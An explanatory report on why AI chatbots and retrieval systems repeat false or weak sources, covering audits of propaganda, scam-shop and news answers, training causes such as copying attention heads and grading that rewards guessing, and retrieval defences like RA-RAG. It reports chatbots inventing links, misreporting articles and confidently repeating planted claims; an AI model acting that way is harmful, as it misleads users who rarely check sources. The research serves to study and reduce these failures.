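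NewsGuard helped run the audit that produced this good result, so the company's audits do not always produce alarming figures. One likely reason the result differed from the hot-dog test is that other sources contradicted the propaganda. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

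Some answers repeated a false claim and added a caveat only later. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video that impersonated the magazine. The answer didn't state until its sixth paragraph that Meta AI could find no official confirmation. This resembles the behaviour of the models that criticised an impossible statistic in their reasoning and then used it.

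### Shops that may not be real

In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five shopping questions about each of 151 brands, such as where to buy the brand and whether it had regional websites. With repeats, this produced 2,265 answers per service. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Podqi published the audit in November, and The Verge was the first to report it.

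A site did not have to be a scam to count as risky. unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026) reports that 351 of the 718 risky domains were suspected fakes, while the other 367 were dead. Podqi included dead domains because anyone could register them again and open a fake shop. An answer also counted if it mentioned a risky site only to warn the shopper, although few did. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, gives the breakdown for the answers that showed a risky site:

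| What the answer did with the risky site | Share |
|---|---|
| Recommended it as a place to shop | 57% |
| Listed it without comment | 34% |
| Warned the shopper | 9% |

About 9% of all answers showed a risky site, and roughly one in 20 recommended one. ChatGPT warned users in 24% of the answers where it showed a risky site, and Perplexity did so in 2% of its own, according to Clubic's *Chatbots IA : 1 fois sur 10, ils vous montrent un site frauduleux*. A warning did not always help. In one answer about Birkenstock, ChatGPT warned that counterfeits were common on cheap marketplaces, then cited a dead domain, birkenstockonsales.com, as its source.

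Answers to questions about regional websites contained risky sites most often, in 16% of cases. These included answers about roughly 40 brands that had no regional shops. Of the risky sites in this group, 36% had a country-code ending or a region's name in their address, so they looked like what the shopper had asked for. Wan and colleagues had found a similar weakness in 2023 models, which favoured passages that closely matched the question.

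Podqi sells protection against such sites, and Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026) notes that Madhappy, one of the tested brands, is a client. The sample also included streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy. But a larger test, published by the firm Searchable in July 2026, found similar problems. It covered more than 72,000 questions about British retailers. Perplexity gave a dead link, a copycat site or the wrong business in 10% of cases, Gemini in 5% and ChatGPT in 4%.

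A web address that a model invents can later become a real scam site. In 2025 research by Netcraft, a security company that also sells brand protection, most of the wrong links that models gave were addresses they had made up and nobody was using. For the later *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, Netcraft sent nearly 3,000 requests for brands' web pages to four AI search services, and some of the wrong links it received led to live sites that attackers controlled.

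### Misreported articles and invented links

The BBC led a much larger audit of news answers, coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries scored more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer separated opinion from fact.

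According to The Sofia Globe's *Study*, a news report on the audit, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems, which the broadcasters defined as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, appeared in 31% of answers. Major accuracy issues, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20%. The 31% figure therefore mostly reflects whether answers credited their sources properly, and does not measure how often a chatbot accepted claims from an unreliable page.

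Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. A year later it did best in Podqi's audit. Google had updated Gemini in between, but the audits also measured different faults. A chatbot can choose decent pages but credit them badly.

The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, because chatbots use their reporting and compete for their audience. The German broadcaster DW's announcement, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, includes a call for regulation and for creators to receive a fair share of the returns.

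Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, ran a smaller test that separates the faults more clearly. Every day for a month, he asked seven chatbots for the five most important news events in Quebec, with a link for each. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* gives his counts, which add up as follows:

| What the link led to | Links |
|---|---|
| An article that the chatbot summarised accurately | 142 |
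| An article that the chatbot misreported, at least in part, or plagiarised | 169 |
| Nothing, because the address was incomplete | 239 |
| Nothing, because the address did not work | 140 |
| An invented source, or a page that was not news | 149 |

ChatGPT misreported one article by adding that an incident north of Quebec City had revived a debate about rural road safety. The article did not mention such a debate, so greater scepticism towards it would not have prevented the error. Only the last row of the table includes poor choices of source, such as lobby groups' pages, and it combines them with inventions.

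Chatbots can also obscure where a story came from. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, an audit published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, tested eight AI search tools with 1,600 queries. Each query gave an excerpt from a news article and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and URL. Searching Google for any of the excerpts returned the original article in the first three results, but the tools still made up links, and some cited reprints or copies instead.

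### How typical the questions are

No outside audit can show how often ordinary users get bad answers, because auditors write their own questions and usually choose ones likely to expose failures. Google called the questions in the propaganda test "rare" and unrepresentative. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard argues that leading questions, and prompts that imitate people trying to spread falsehoods, test chatbots where the stakes are highest. That is a good reason to ask such questions, but not to treat the failure rate as an average for all users. A fair estimate would need a random sample of real conversations, which only the companies have.

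The results also go out of date quickly, partly because companies fix the failures that auditors report. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. Repeating the test would then give a better score, even if Bing had not improved at judging sources.

Audits cannot easily show whether a chatbot avoids bad sources because of its model or its search engine. Gemini's low rate of risky shops might mean that the model recognised and rejected fakes, or that Google's search rarely returned any. To find out, an auditor would need to see the search results behind each answer, or give several models the same results.

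A chatbot's choice of sources matters more because few users check the sources themselves. In the Reuters Institute's survey for 2026, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

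## Why training leaves models inclined to accept what they read

Models given the same documents differ greatly in how readily they accept a false page, and some of that difference must come from training.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of documents. In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers, and later training rewards answers that people prefer or that pass an automated check. Any of these stages could teach a model to accept what it reads. The best evidence for a cause is an experiment in which changing one part of training changes how the model treats weak sources. Few suspected causes have such evidence.

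### Pretraining usually leaves out the source

Pretraining documents usually reach the model as plain text, without the web address, author or date. The model can often infer the kind of source from the style, but it rarely learns which site a claim came from.

Next-word prediction also rewards a model for staying consistent with a text, including its errors. If an article gives the wrong year for a battle in its first line, it will probably repeat that year later. The best prediction is then the wrong year, even if the model has seen the right one elsewhere.

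Khalifa and colleagues (2024) tried to restore the missing source information in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. They trained a model to associate each document's facts with an identifier for that document, then fine-tuned it to cite the identifier when it answered a question. In tests on synthetic data, the model could name the document where it had learned a fact, with little loss in its ability to predict ordinary text. However, the training did not teach it to trust some sources more than others.

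In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao and colleagues put each page's web address before its text for most of pretraining, then left the addresses out at the end. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way needed 33% less data to match the results of ordinary training. Starting a prompt to the finished model with Wikipedia's address made harmful text less likely, and starting it with an invented address, factquizmaster.com, improved answers to general-knowledge questions.

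The model had therefore learned to associate web addresses with kinds of writing. But training with scrambled addresses gave a similar benefit, so the gain seems to come from grouping pages by site, not from the site names. If an invented address can improve the model's answers, a forger could presumably choose one that makes them worse.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues came closest to testing trust itself, in *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources* (2024). They gave famous people code names and fine-tuned a model on statements of who each name stood for, along with questions and answers about the names. Each statement began with one of two random strings, and only statements with the first string agreed with the answers. They then trained the model on statements about new code names, without questions. In testing, the model answered questions about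 these new names better when their statements had begun with the first string.

A model can learn which labels mark useful text and then absorb more from text with those labels. However, this happens while the model's weights are changing, and reading a search result does not change them. The labels tested were also far more consistent markers of useful text than any website is.

None of the three experiments tested whether a lack of source labels makes models credulous about retrieved pages. A direct test would pretrain two copies of a model, one with source addresses and one without, and give both the same weak documents. The 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested generally preferred information from government agencies to information from social media users, which is some evidence against this explanation because it shows that ordinary training teaches models something about sources.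 Developers also remove many poor documents before pretraining, which may give a model less practice with them.

### Attention heads that copy

A model's layers contain attention heads, components that carry information forward from earlier words in the text. Some heads specialise in copying. When a word reappears, they make the model more likely to continue as the text did the first time. This helps the model predict documents, which often repeat names and phrases, but it can also lead the model to copy a false statement from the context into its answer.

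Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 and Pythia models a false sentence such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Some attention heads pushed the models towards the city in the sentence, and others towards the capital they had learned in training. By changing the strength of a single head, the researchers could make a model give the false city 88% of the time.

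GPT-2 and Pythia had only been pretrained, so models can answer from a false sentence instead of a stored fact even without chatbot training or fine-tuning on retrieved documents. Later training may strengthen or weaken this tendency.

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), Jin and colleagues switched off attention heads in eight models. Switching off heads that favoured the context increased the models' use of memory by 44.0%, and switching off heads that favoured memory increased their use of the context by 38.5%. However, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that some of the most influential heads support both the context and memory.

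These interventions show that the heads cause copying, at least for short factual answers, but not that they respond to the quality of a source. Weakening a copying head makes a model less likely to repeat a false page, and presumably a true one too. Shapira and colleagues had the same problem when they disabled weights that supported agreement with the user.

Copying also doesn't fully explain how models respond when several sources disagree. Pradhan and Goley calculated how much each component of Qwen3 32B pushed its estimate towards the analyst or towards the other three sources. The layers between the attention heads, which process each word's activations separately, contributed four to eight times as much as the heads. A small group of late heads reduced the influence of unsuitable jargon in all three scenarios, so heads can help a model discount a source as well as copy from it.

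### Exercises in which the supplied text is right

Developers often fine-tune models to answer from supplied passages. If every training example includes a passage containing the correct answer and rewards the model for giving that answer, the model can earn full reward by copying, without checking whether the passage is true.

Longpre and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of such training in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They trained models to answer from passages, then replaced the answer in each passage with another name. Models trained with better passages relied less on memory and more on the altered text. Adding altered passages to the training, with the substituted name marked as correct, made the models follow the text even more closely and improved results on unfamiliar test sets by 4% to 7%.

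Longpre and colleagues considered models' reliance on memory a fault and trained it out of them. This was sensible for models that often ignored a good document, and the FaithEval benchmark still rewards following the document over memory. So some of what looks like credulity is a skill that developers wanted. This is one of the better-supported causes because the researchers changed the training and measured the result, though their models were much smaller and simpler than today's chatbots.

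Removing the gold passage from some training questions does not necessarily teach a model caution. *RAFT* (2024), a method for fine-tuning a model on a specialised collection, mixes gold passages with unhelpful ones and leaves the gold passage out of a share of the questions. In its experiments, the best share of questions with a gold passage ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the test set. When the gold passage was missing, the model still had to produce the correct answer, which teaches it to remember the collection rather than to abstain or reject a false page.

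A similar problem may affect the training that rewards models for solving problems with checkable answers. If a maths problem involves a train travelling at 80 kilometres an hour, a model that doubts the speed will only lose marks. Pradhan and Goley argue that this training teaches models to reason from the numbers they receive without checking them. They suggest that models may need exercises in which some premises are false. Nobody has yet shown that such exercises would teach models which premises to doubt, and they could instead make models distrustful in general, as the checklist did.

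Fine-tuning on sound passages is more likely to strengthen a habit that pretraining created than to be its main cause, since GPT-2 and Pythia often accepted false passages without such fine-tuning.

### Grading that makes a guess free

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because most tests reward it. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a guess is right with probability p. Its expected score is:

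p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

Abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero, even if the chance of being right is one in a thousand. If a wrong answer instead costs c points, the expected score of a guess becomes:

p − c(1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and not answering earns zero. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is above zero only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). It should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty is one point, or more than 75% sure when the penalty is three points.

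| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Lose 1 point if wrong | Lose 3 points if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions state a required confidence t and that the penalty for a wrong answer be t / (1 − t), so that a model can expect to gain by answering only when its confidence is above t.

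How a test is graded can change which model ranks higher. In an article that accompanied the paper, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, but if each error lost a point, it would score −51 per hundred questions, compared with −4 for the newer model.

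The argument concerns questions answered from memory, but it also applies to retrieved documents. In the earlier example, a budget could be any of a thousand figures, and an anonymous post is right one time in three. A blind guess scores 0.001 on average, and copying the post scores 0.33. Without a penalty for wrong answers, a model should copy the post even though it is probably wrong. If a wrong answer loses one point, copying scores −0.33 on average, so the model should abstain.

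This fits o3's behaviour in the SMeL Test, where it repeated fan fiction when it had no other source but preferred an encyclopedia when it had one. A model trained to get the most points on questions with no penalty for wrong answers would do the same. The incentive cannot explain why a model would pick the worse of two sources, as when it follows copies of a social media post over a government agency, because that lowers its score whether or not wrong answers are penalised.

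*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the incentive to guess by giving correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers three different rewards, instead of treating abstentions like wrong answers. This reduced false answers by 28.9% compared with ordinary reward training, and it helped both with and without retrieved documents. The result shows that rewards for guessing cause guessing in the models tested. Their contribution to guessing in commercial chatbots is unknown, because the companies don't publish their full reward schemes.

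A penalty also doesn't show which pages are weak. If a model wrongly assigns a forged notice a 95% chance of being right, it will still repeat the notice under all three schemes in the table.

### Raters who reward the look of rigour

Developers often ask people to choose the better of two answers, then train the model to produce the kind of answer these raters prefer. If raters favour answers that look rigorous, the model may learn to write that way, and perhaps also to trust retrieved documents that look rigorous.

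Pradhan and Goley cite Eriksson (2012), who found that a meaningless equation made research seem better to non-experts, and Weisberg and colleagues (2008), who found that irrelevant neuroscience made poor explanations more convincing. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found the same kind of bias in people rating language models, who noticed fewer factual errors when an answer sounded more assertive. The paper also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

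This supports only the first half of the explanation, because nobody has shown that writing in an assertive tone leads a model to believe assertive sources. Pradhan and Goley suggest that models may inherit their raters' biases, but they did not test this. Their results from the public versions of OLMo 3 offer the idea little support, since the model already missed impossible statistics before preference training. That training also slightly reduced how much a sound description of the method increased the analyst's influence, from 0.61 to 0.50 on their index.

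The comparison does not fully rule out the influence of raters, because developers often use other models to write the example answers for fine-tuning, and those models may themselves have learned from human preferences. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of a model on the same pairs of answers, one using the choices of ordinary raters and the other using the choices of people who had checked the facts.

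### Chat training and confidence

Training a model as a chatbot also makes it overconfident in its answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open-weight models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It tests the tuned versions with and without the chat format, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

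| Model | Before tuning | After tuning, plain text | After tuning, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, tuning raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 percentage points and accuracy by 3.7 points. The chat format raised ECE by another 2.7 points and accuracy by another 1.1. The damage to calibration varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B stayed fairly well calibrated, while Gemma 3 4B became very poorly calibrated. However, when the researchers measured confidence by asking whether a given answer was true, the chat format improved calibration for three of the six models.

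The researchers then showed each model a question with an answer already filled in, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how confident it was in that answer. The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how the researchers measured confidence. The stated percentage rose by 35 points for Qwen3 30B and by 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers went through all four options in turn rather than letting the models choose, so placing an answer in the assistant's turn was enough to raise their confidence in it.

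The effect also suggests a simple remedy. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.10 to 0.26 on average. The answer doesn't change, but the model's stated confidence is a better guide to whether it is right.

The overconfidence may come partly from the reward models that developers use to score answers during training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

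None of these tests included retrieved documents, so they don't show that chat training makes a model accept what it reads, but they may help explain what happens afterwards. Once a model has taken a figure from a weak page and repeated it in a reply, it might treat the figure as its own and become more confident in it, although nobody has tested this. The same effect could also help a model resist false text. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a false sentence less often when it had already given its own answer.

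### What developers ask for

Developers say they do not want credulous models. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company trains its Claude models to have, says Claude should use good judgement about search results, documents and the output of other software. This includes "showing appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites", while reasonably trusting a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault. This is close to selective discernment, but the passage does not explain how to recognise an unreliable site or how much to discount it.

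OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), focuses more on commands hidden in web pages. In the October 2025 edition, a section on untrusted data says that "a random web page should not be trusted at all". The sentence is about whether a model should obey instructions it finds in tool output. If a page tells the model to recommend a certain brand, the model should treat this as information and not as an order. But the section does not settle how far the model should believe a page that falsely states the brand won a safety award, so a model could follow the rule perfectly and still accept every false claim it read.

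The same section recommends that developers tell the model enough about each tool for it to judge how trustworthy the output is. Developers often give the model little more than the text of a page, as the default settings of common libraries show.

OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently on October 29, 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new edition lists honesty and transparency among five central values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should be open about what they know and don't know. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two most recent editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the rules about whose instructions take priority essentially unchanged. However, the list of risks now includes manipulation by third parties, and whoever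 wrote a false page could count as one.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. A written standard can influence a model only through training, and a sentence in it about unreliable websites may have little effect if thousands of exercises reward the model for copying the supplied text.

### What the differences between models imply

Three changes to training have changed how models behave. Models follow passages more closely after training on good or altered ones, guess less when training penalises wrong answers more than abstentions, and become overconfident after chat training. Copying heads have been shown to carry claims into the answer, but they don't explain why training left the model so ready to use those claims. The loss of provenance and the preferences of human raters are plausible causes that have not been tested directly.

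As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, most large models learn from text without source labels, and all of them learn to predict the next word. These shared features of pretraining may make models generally inclined to accept text, but they can't explain why models differ. When two sources swapped track records, for example, GPT-6 Sol always changed its answer and Qwen3.8-27B never did. Something else must strengthen or reduce the inclination, and the candidates include later training, model size and the selection of pretraining data. Outsiders can't separate their effects because new models usually change all three at once.

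Written standards do not explain the differences between models either. Anthropic applies the same constitution to all its general-access models, but Claude Sonnet 5 adopted users' claims far more often than Claude Opus 5 did in the tests by Shapira and colleagues.

The same model can also behave very differently from one task to another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed nearly every false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, but never recommended the planted products in the tests by Chen and colleagues. The first task resembles a reading exercise, where the supplied text is normally right, while the second resembles shopping advice, where sellers have an obvious motive to mislead. Training may have made the model more likely to reject advertising but not plain statements of fact. If so, developers can't assume that improving a model's score on one kind of weak source will improve how it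 handles others.

The differences do show that a model built from next-word prediction need not be credulous. To find out which part of training reduces credulity, researchers would need intermediate versions of a model that handles sources well. OLMo 3's developers publish intermediate versions of their model, but OLMo is among the models that handled impossible statistics badly.

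## Choosing what enters a retrieval database

Developers who build on another company's model usually can't change how it was trained, but they can choose which documents it reads. In a system with its own database, a document goes through four steps to reach the model: the developer approves its source, software cleans and labels the text, a search ranks it against other documents, and the system selects a few passages for the context. A check at any of these steps can exclude good documents as well as weak ones.

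### Approved sources

The strictest check is a list of approved sources. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested the benefits and drawbacks of such a list. They studied a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, ahead of a referendum on reopening membership talks. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles that the service's editors had approved and once from the open web. Five social science students with a background in EU affairs reviewed most of the answers.

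| | Approved articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with at least one source that a reviewer flagged | 6% | 35% |
| Reviews that found the question answered | 49% | 92% |
| Of those, reviews that found the answer publishable with minor edits | 87% | 72% |

The first row is not a fair comparison, because reviewers could flag approved articles only as outdated and web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The second row shows the drawback more clearly. The approved articles dated from 2011 to 2013 and often had nothing on the current debate. In those cases the model usually replied that it lacked the information.

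Naming trusted sites in the prompt while leaving the search open raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%, so a developer who wants answers to cite only listed sites has to enforce the list in the search tool. Reading the answers would not have exposed all the weak sources, because web answers with a flagged source were about as likely as the others to read well and address the question.

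### Reliability ratings in chatbots

Few developers can vet thousands of sites themselves, so some may buy ratings to decide which sites to include. NewsGuard announced in May 2026 that its browser extension shows its ratings beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. A reader can see, for example, that the Russian state news agency TASS scores 15 out of 100, but only after the chatbot has read TASS and written its answer. NewsGuard did not report that OpenAI or Google uses the ratings to choose sources.

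A month later, NewsGuard launched a chatbot that answers only from the 12,000 publishers the company rates as generally reliable, out of more than 36,000 it has rated. The launch announcement gives a 35% rate of false claims for leading AI models on controversial news topics, but no rate for the new chatbot.

### Retracted papers

A database limited to reputable journals will still include papers that those journals later retracted (withdrew after publication). *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) found about a third of 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a large collection of research papers. In a sample of 145 of the papers found there, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection.

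Retracted papers also turn up in chatbots' answers. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025 with 15 retracted papers, including the ten most cited on record. For each paper, a tool had to complete five tasks, which ranged from giving an overview of the topic to explaining why the journal had retracted the paper. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five tasks right for eight papers. Three tools built for researchers (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did not get all five right for any paper. Each tool included between two and eight of the 15 papers in its topic overviews without a warning. The scoring was strict, since calling a paper "controversial" counted as a failure.

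The University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors* describes an earlier test in which ChatGPT wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers and never mentioned the retractions or other problems. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* reports that when the researchers asked ChatGPT about specific claims from retracted papers, it called them true, partly true or consistent with research almost two thirds of the time. Some of the claims may well be true, because a retraction does not make everything in a paper false.

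A system can't rely on the model to identify retracted papers from memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models without web access about 161 widely publicised retracted papers. The models wrongly described 82% to 88% of these papers as not retracted, though they very rarely labelled a sound paper as retracted. Judging papers by their content was no substitute, because when Thelwall asked whether published papers contained clear errors, Gemma 3 27B answered yes for at least 97% of the papers in each of eight journals.

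The models did much better when a paper was labelled as retracted. Three papers in Thelwall's comparison set had titles beginning with "RETRACTED:", and models given the full text identified them as retracted in eight of nine attempts. The sample is tiny, but it suggests an easy remedy, which is to look up each paper in a database such as Retraction Watch and add its retraction status to the text. The check needs repeating regularly because a journal may retract a paper after the system has stored it.

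*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for this, which a developer can compute from Retraction Watch and Crossref records:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all papers cited as support)

A system scores 0.95 if it cites 40 papers as support and doesn't warn that two of them were retracted. Retractions are so rare overall that a system that doesn't check for them may still average about 0.998, so the score is useful mainly on topics where they are more common, which may include stem-cell research. *Dead Science Walking* cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell papers in their answers.

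Checking whether each paper has been retracted does not catch later work that relies on a retracted one. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* reports that, in a random sample of 400 retracted papers, 53% were cited at least once by work published a year or more after the retraction. Deleting every retracted paper would lose some sound findings. Among the retracted papers matched in peS2o, the notices gave plagiarism as a reason for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%, and neither means that the results are wrong. Labeling a retracted paper instead of deleting it also puts the retraction in the context, where it can correct findings the model may remember from training.

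### Copies, dates and origins

When the system splits an admitted document into pieces, each piece should keep the page's date, author, publisher and any warning.

This is also the stage for removing duplicates. Software that compares wording finds reprints easily but can miss reworded copies, as Metales and colleagues found. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), which reviews methods for reconciling conflicting sources, describes how shared mistakes can reveal copying. If two websites give the same wrong opening year for a bridge and misspell the engineer's name in the same way, one probably copied from the other, since independent authors seldom make the same mistakes. The method fails when websites copy from an accurate source, because they then share few mistakes. It also requires some idea of which statements are mistakes, so programs that use it alternate between estimating which websites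 copied and which statements are true, using each estimate to improve the other.

Removing duplicates can discard good material too. A corrected news story may differ from the original by one number, and software that keeps the first version it finds could throw away the correction. Reports from two inspectors who fill in the same standard form may also look like copies of each other. It is safer to group similar documents, show the model the latest version, and keep a record of the others.

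### Ranking by credibility as well as relevance

A ranking can favour credible sources without banning the rest. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiply each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source:

score = similarity × source weight

They chose the weights themselves, including 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government pages, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A blog post with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.45 and ranks below a government page with a similarity of 0.6, which scores 0.54.

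In a test with ten questions and 120 health documents, weighting documents by their labels raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%. The share of deliberately false documents fell only from 32% to 28%, although all of them had low-weight labels, and it rose for two questions. Weighting can move a false document down only if there are enough better documents on the topic to take its place.

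A language model can also supply the ratings. In *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026), five small Qwen and Llama models rated websites by their addresses alone, then answered 120 yes-or-no questions using the top-rated pages. Accuracy was between 64% and 75% with the three highest-rated pages out of ten, between 51% and 58% with all ten, and between 42% and 58% with the three that the models rated most relevant. The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose topics prone to misinformation and mixed prominent and obscure sites.

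When the models compared several sites at once, showing them text from the pages usually made their ratings worse. But the benchmark measured authority by PageRank, which depends on the links to a site. The text may have distracted the models, or it may have contained evidence of quality that links don't capture.

Relevance is a particularly poor guide when the question contains a mistake. Someone who asks how shark cartilage stops tumours will tend to get pages that assume it does. In *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) added false beliefs or distractions to questions with known answers, then trained a ranking model on how often each page still led a language model to the right answer. On 3,610 altered questions, accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 40.9% for an ordinary relevance ranker. Abstaining on the fifth of questions with the weakest evidence raised it to 62.0%.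 The method needs no list of trusted sites, but training requires known answers.

Some systems also count agreement. *MIRAGE* (2026) scores a claim by adding three terms: ln(1 + n), where n is the number of independent sources that support the claim; half of a trust value between 0.2 and 0.9; and a smaller term for search rank. It is designed to give agreement more weight than trust. If rank is equal, two sites with the lowest trust value outscore one site with the highest, by about 1.20 to 1.14. The method therefore depends on whether the sources it counts as independent really are.

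### RA-RAG: estimating reliability from agreement

The source weights described so far come from a person's opinion, from links or from a model's assessment of a web address. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that adjusts the weights according to users' feedback. However, users who can't recognise a wrong answer may rate it highly and so raise the weight of its source.

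Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate the weights from how often sources agree. Their method, RA-RAG, which they presented at the EMNLP conference in 2025, needs a set of test questions but not the answers. It works as follows for N sources:

1. Give every source i the same weight, vᵢ = 1.
2. For each question j, have a model answer from each source's documents separately, or reply "I don't know". Add up the weights of the sources behind each answer u, and pick the answer with the highest total: ŷⱼ = argmaxᵤ Σᵢ vᵢ · 1(yᵢⱼ = u). Here yᵢⱼ is the answer from source i, and 1(…) equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.
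3. Estimate the reliability wᵢ of each source as the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out "I don't know".
4. Set the new weights to vᵢ = N·wᵢ − 1, and repeat from step 2 until they stop changing.

With five sources, a source with a reliability of 0.9 gets a weight of 3.5 and one with a reliability of 0.4 gets a weight of 1, so one good source can outvote three poor ones.

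The answer in step 2 has to come from the source, not the model's own knowledge, so a small checking model changes the answer to "I don't know" if the documents don't support it. In one test, leaving out this check lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 49.0%.

RA-RAG queries sources from most to least reliable, stops once four have supplied an answer, and takes a weighted vote. With 1,000 sources, stopping at four answers cut the text processed by 99% and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

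The table shows Llama 3 8B's percentage accuracy on Natural Questions with nine sources. Good sources gave true information 90% of the time, and bad sources did so 10% of the time.

| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Equal vote | RA-RAG | Vote using the true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| 4 | 45.8 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| 5 | 40.9 | 55.7 | 67.2 | 67.0 |
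| 7 | 29.4 | 32.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

RA-RAG did almost exactly as well as a vote that used the sources' true reliabilities, even with seven bad sources. It worked because good sources agreed with each other more often than bad ones did. Whenever a source gave false information, the researchers picked one of nine wrong answers at random, so bad sources rarely gave the same answer.

RA-RAG can give more weight to less accurate sources when those sources copy from one another. Suppose two of five sources are always right, and the other three copy from one another and share the same mistake on one question in five. In the first round, the mistake wins by three votes to two. The copiers then match every winning answer, which gives them a reliability of 1 and a weight of 4, while the accurate sources get a reliability of 0.8 and a weight of 3. In the next round, the mistake wins by 12 to 6, and the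 weights stop changing.

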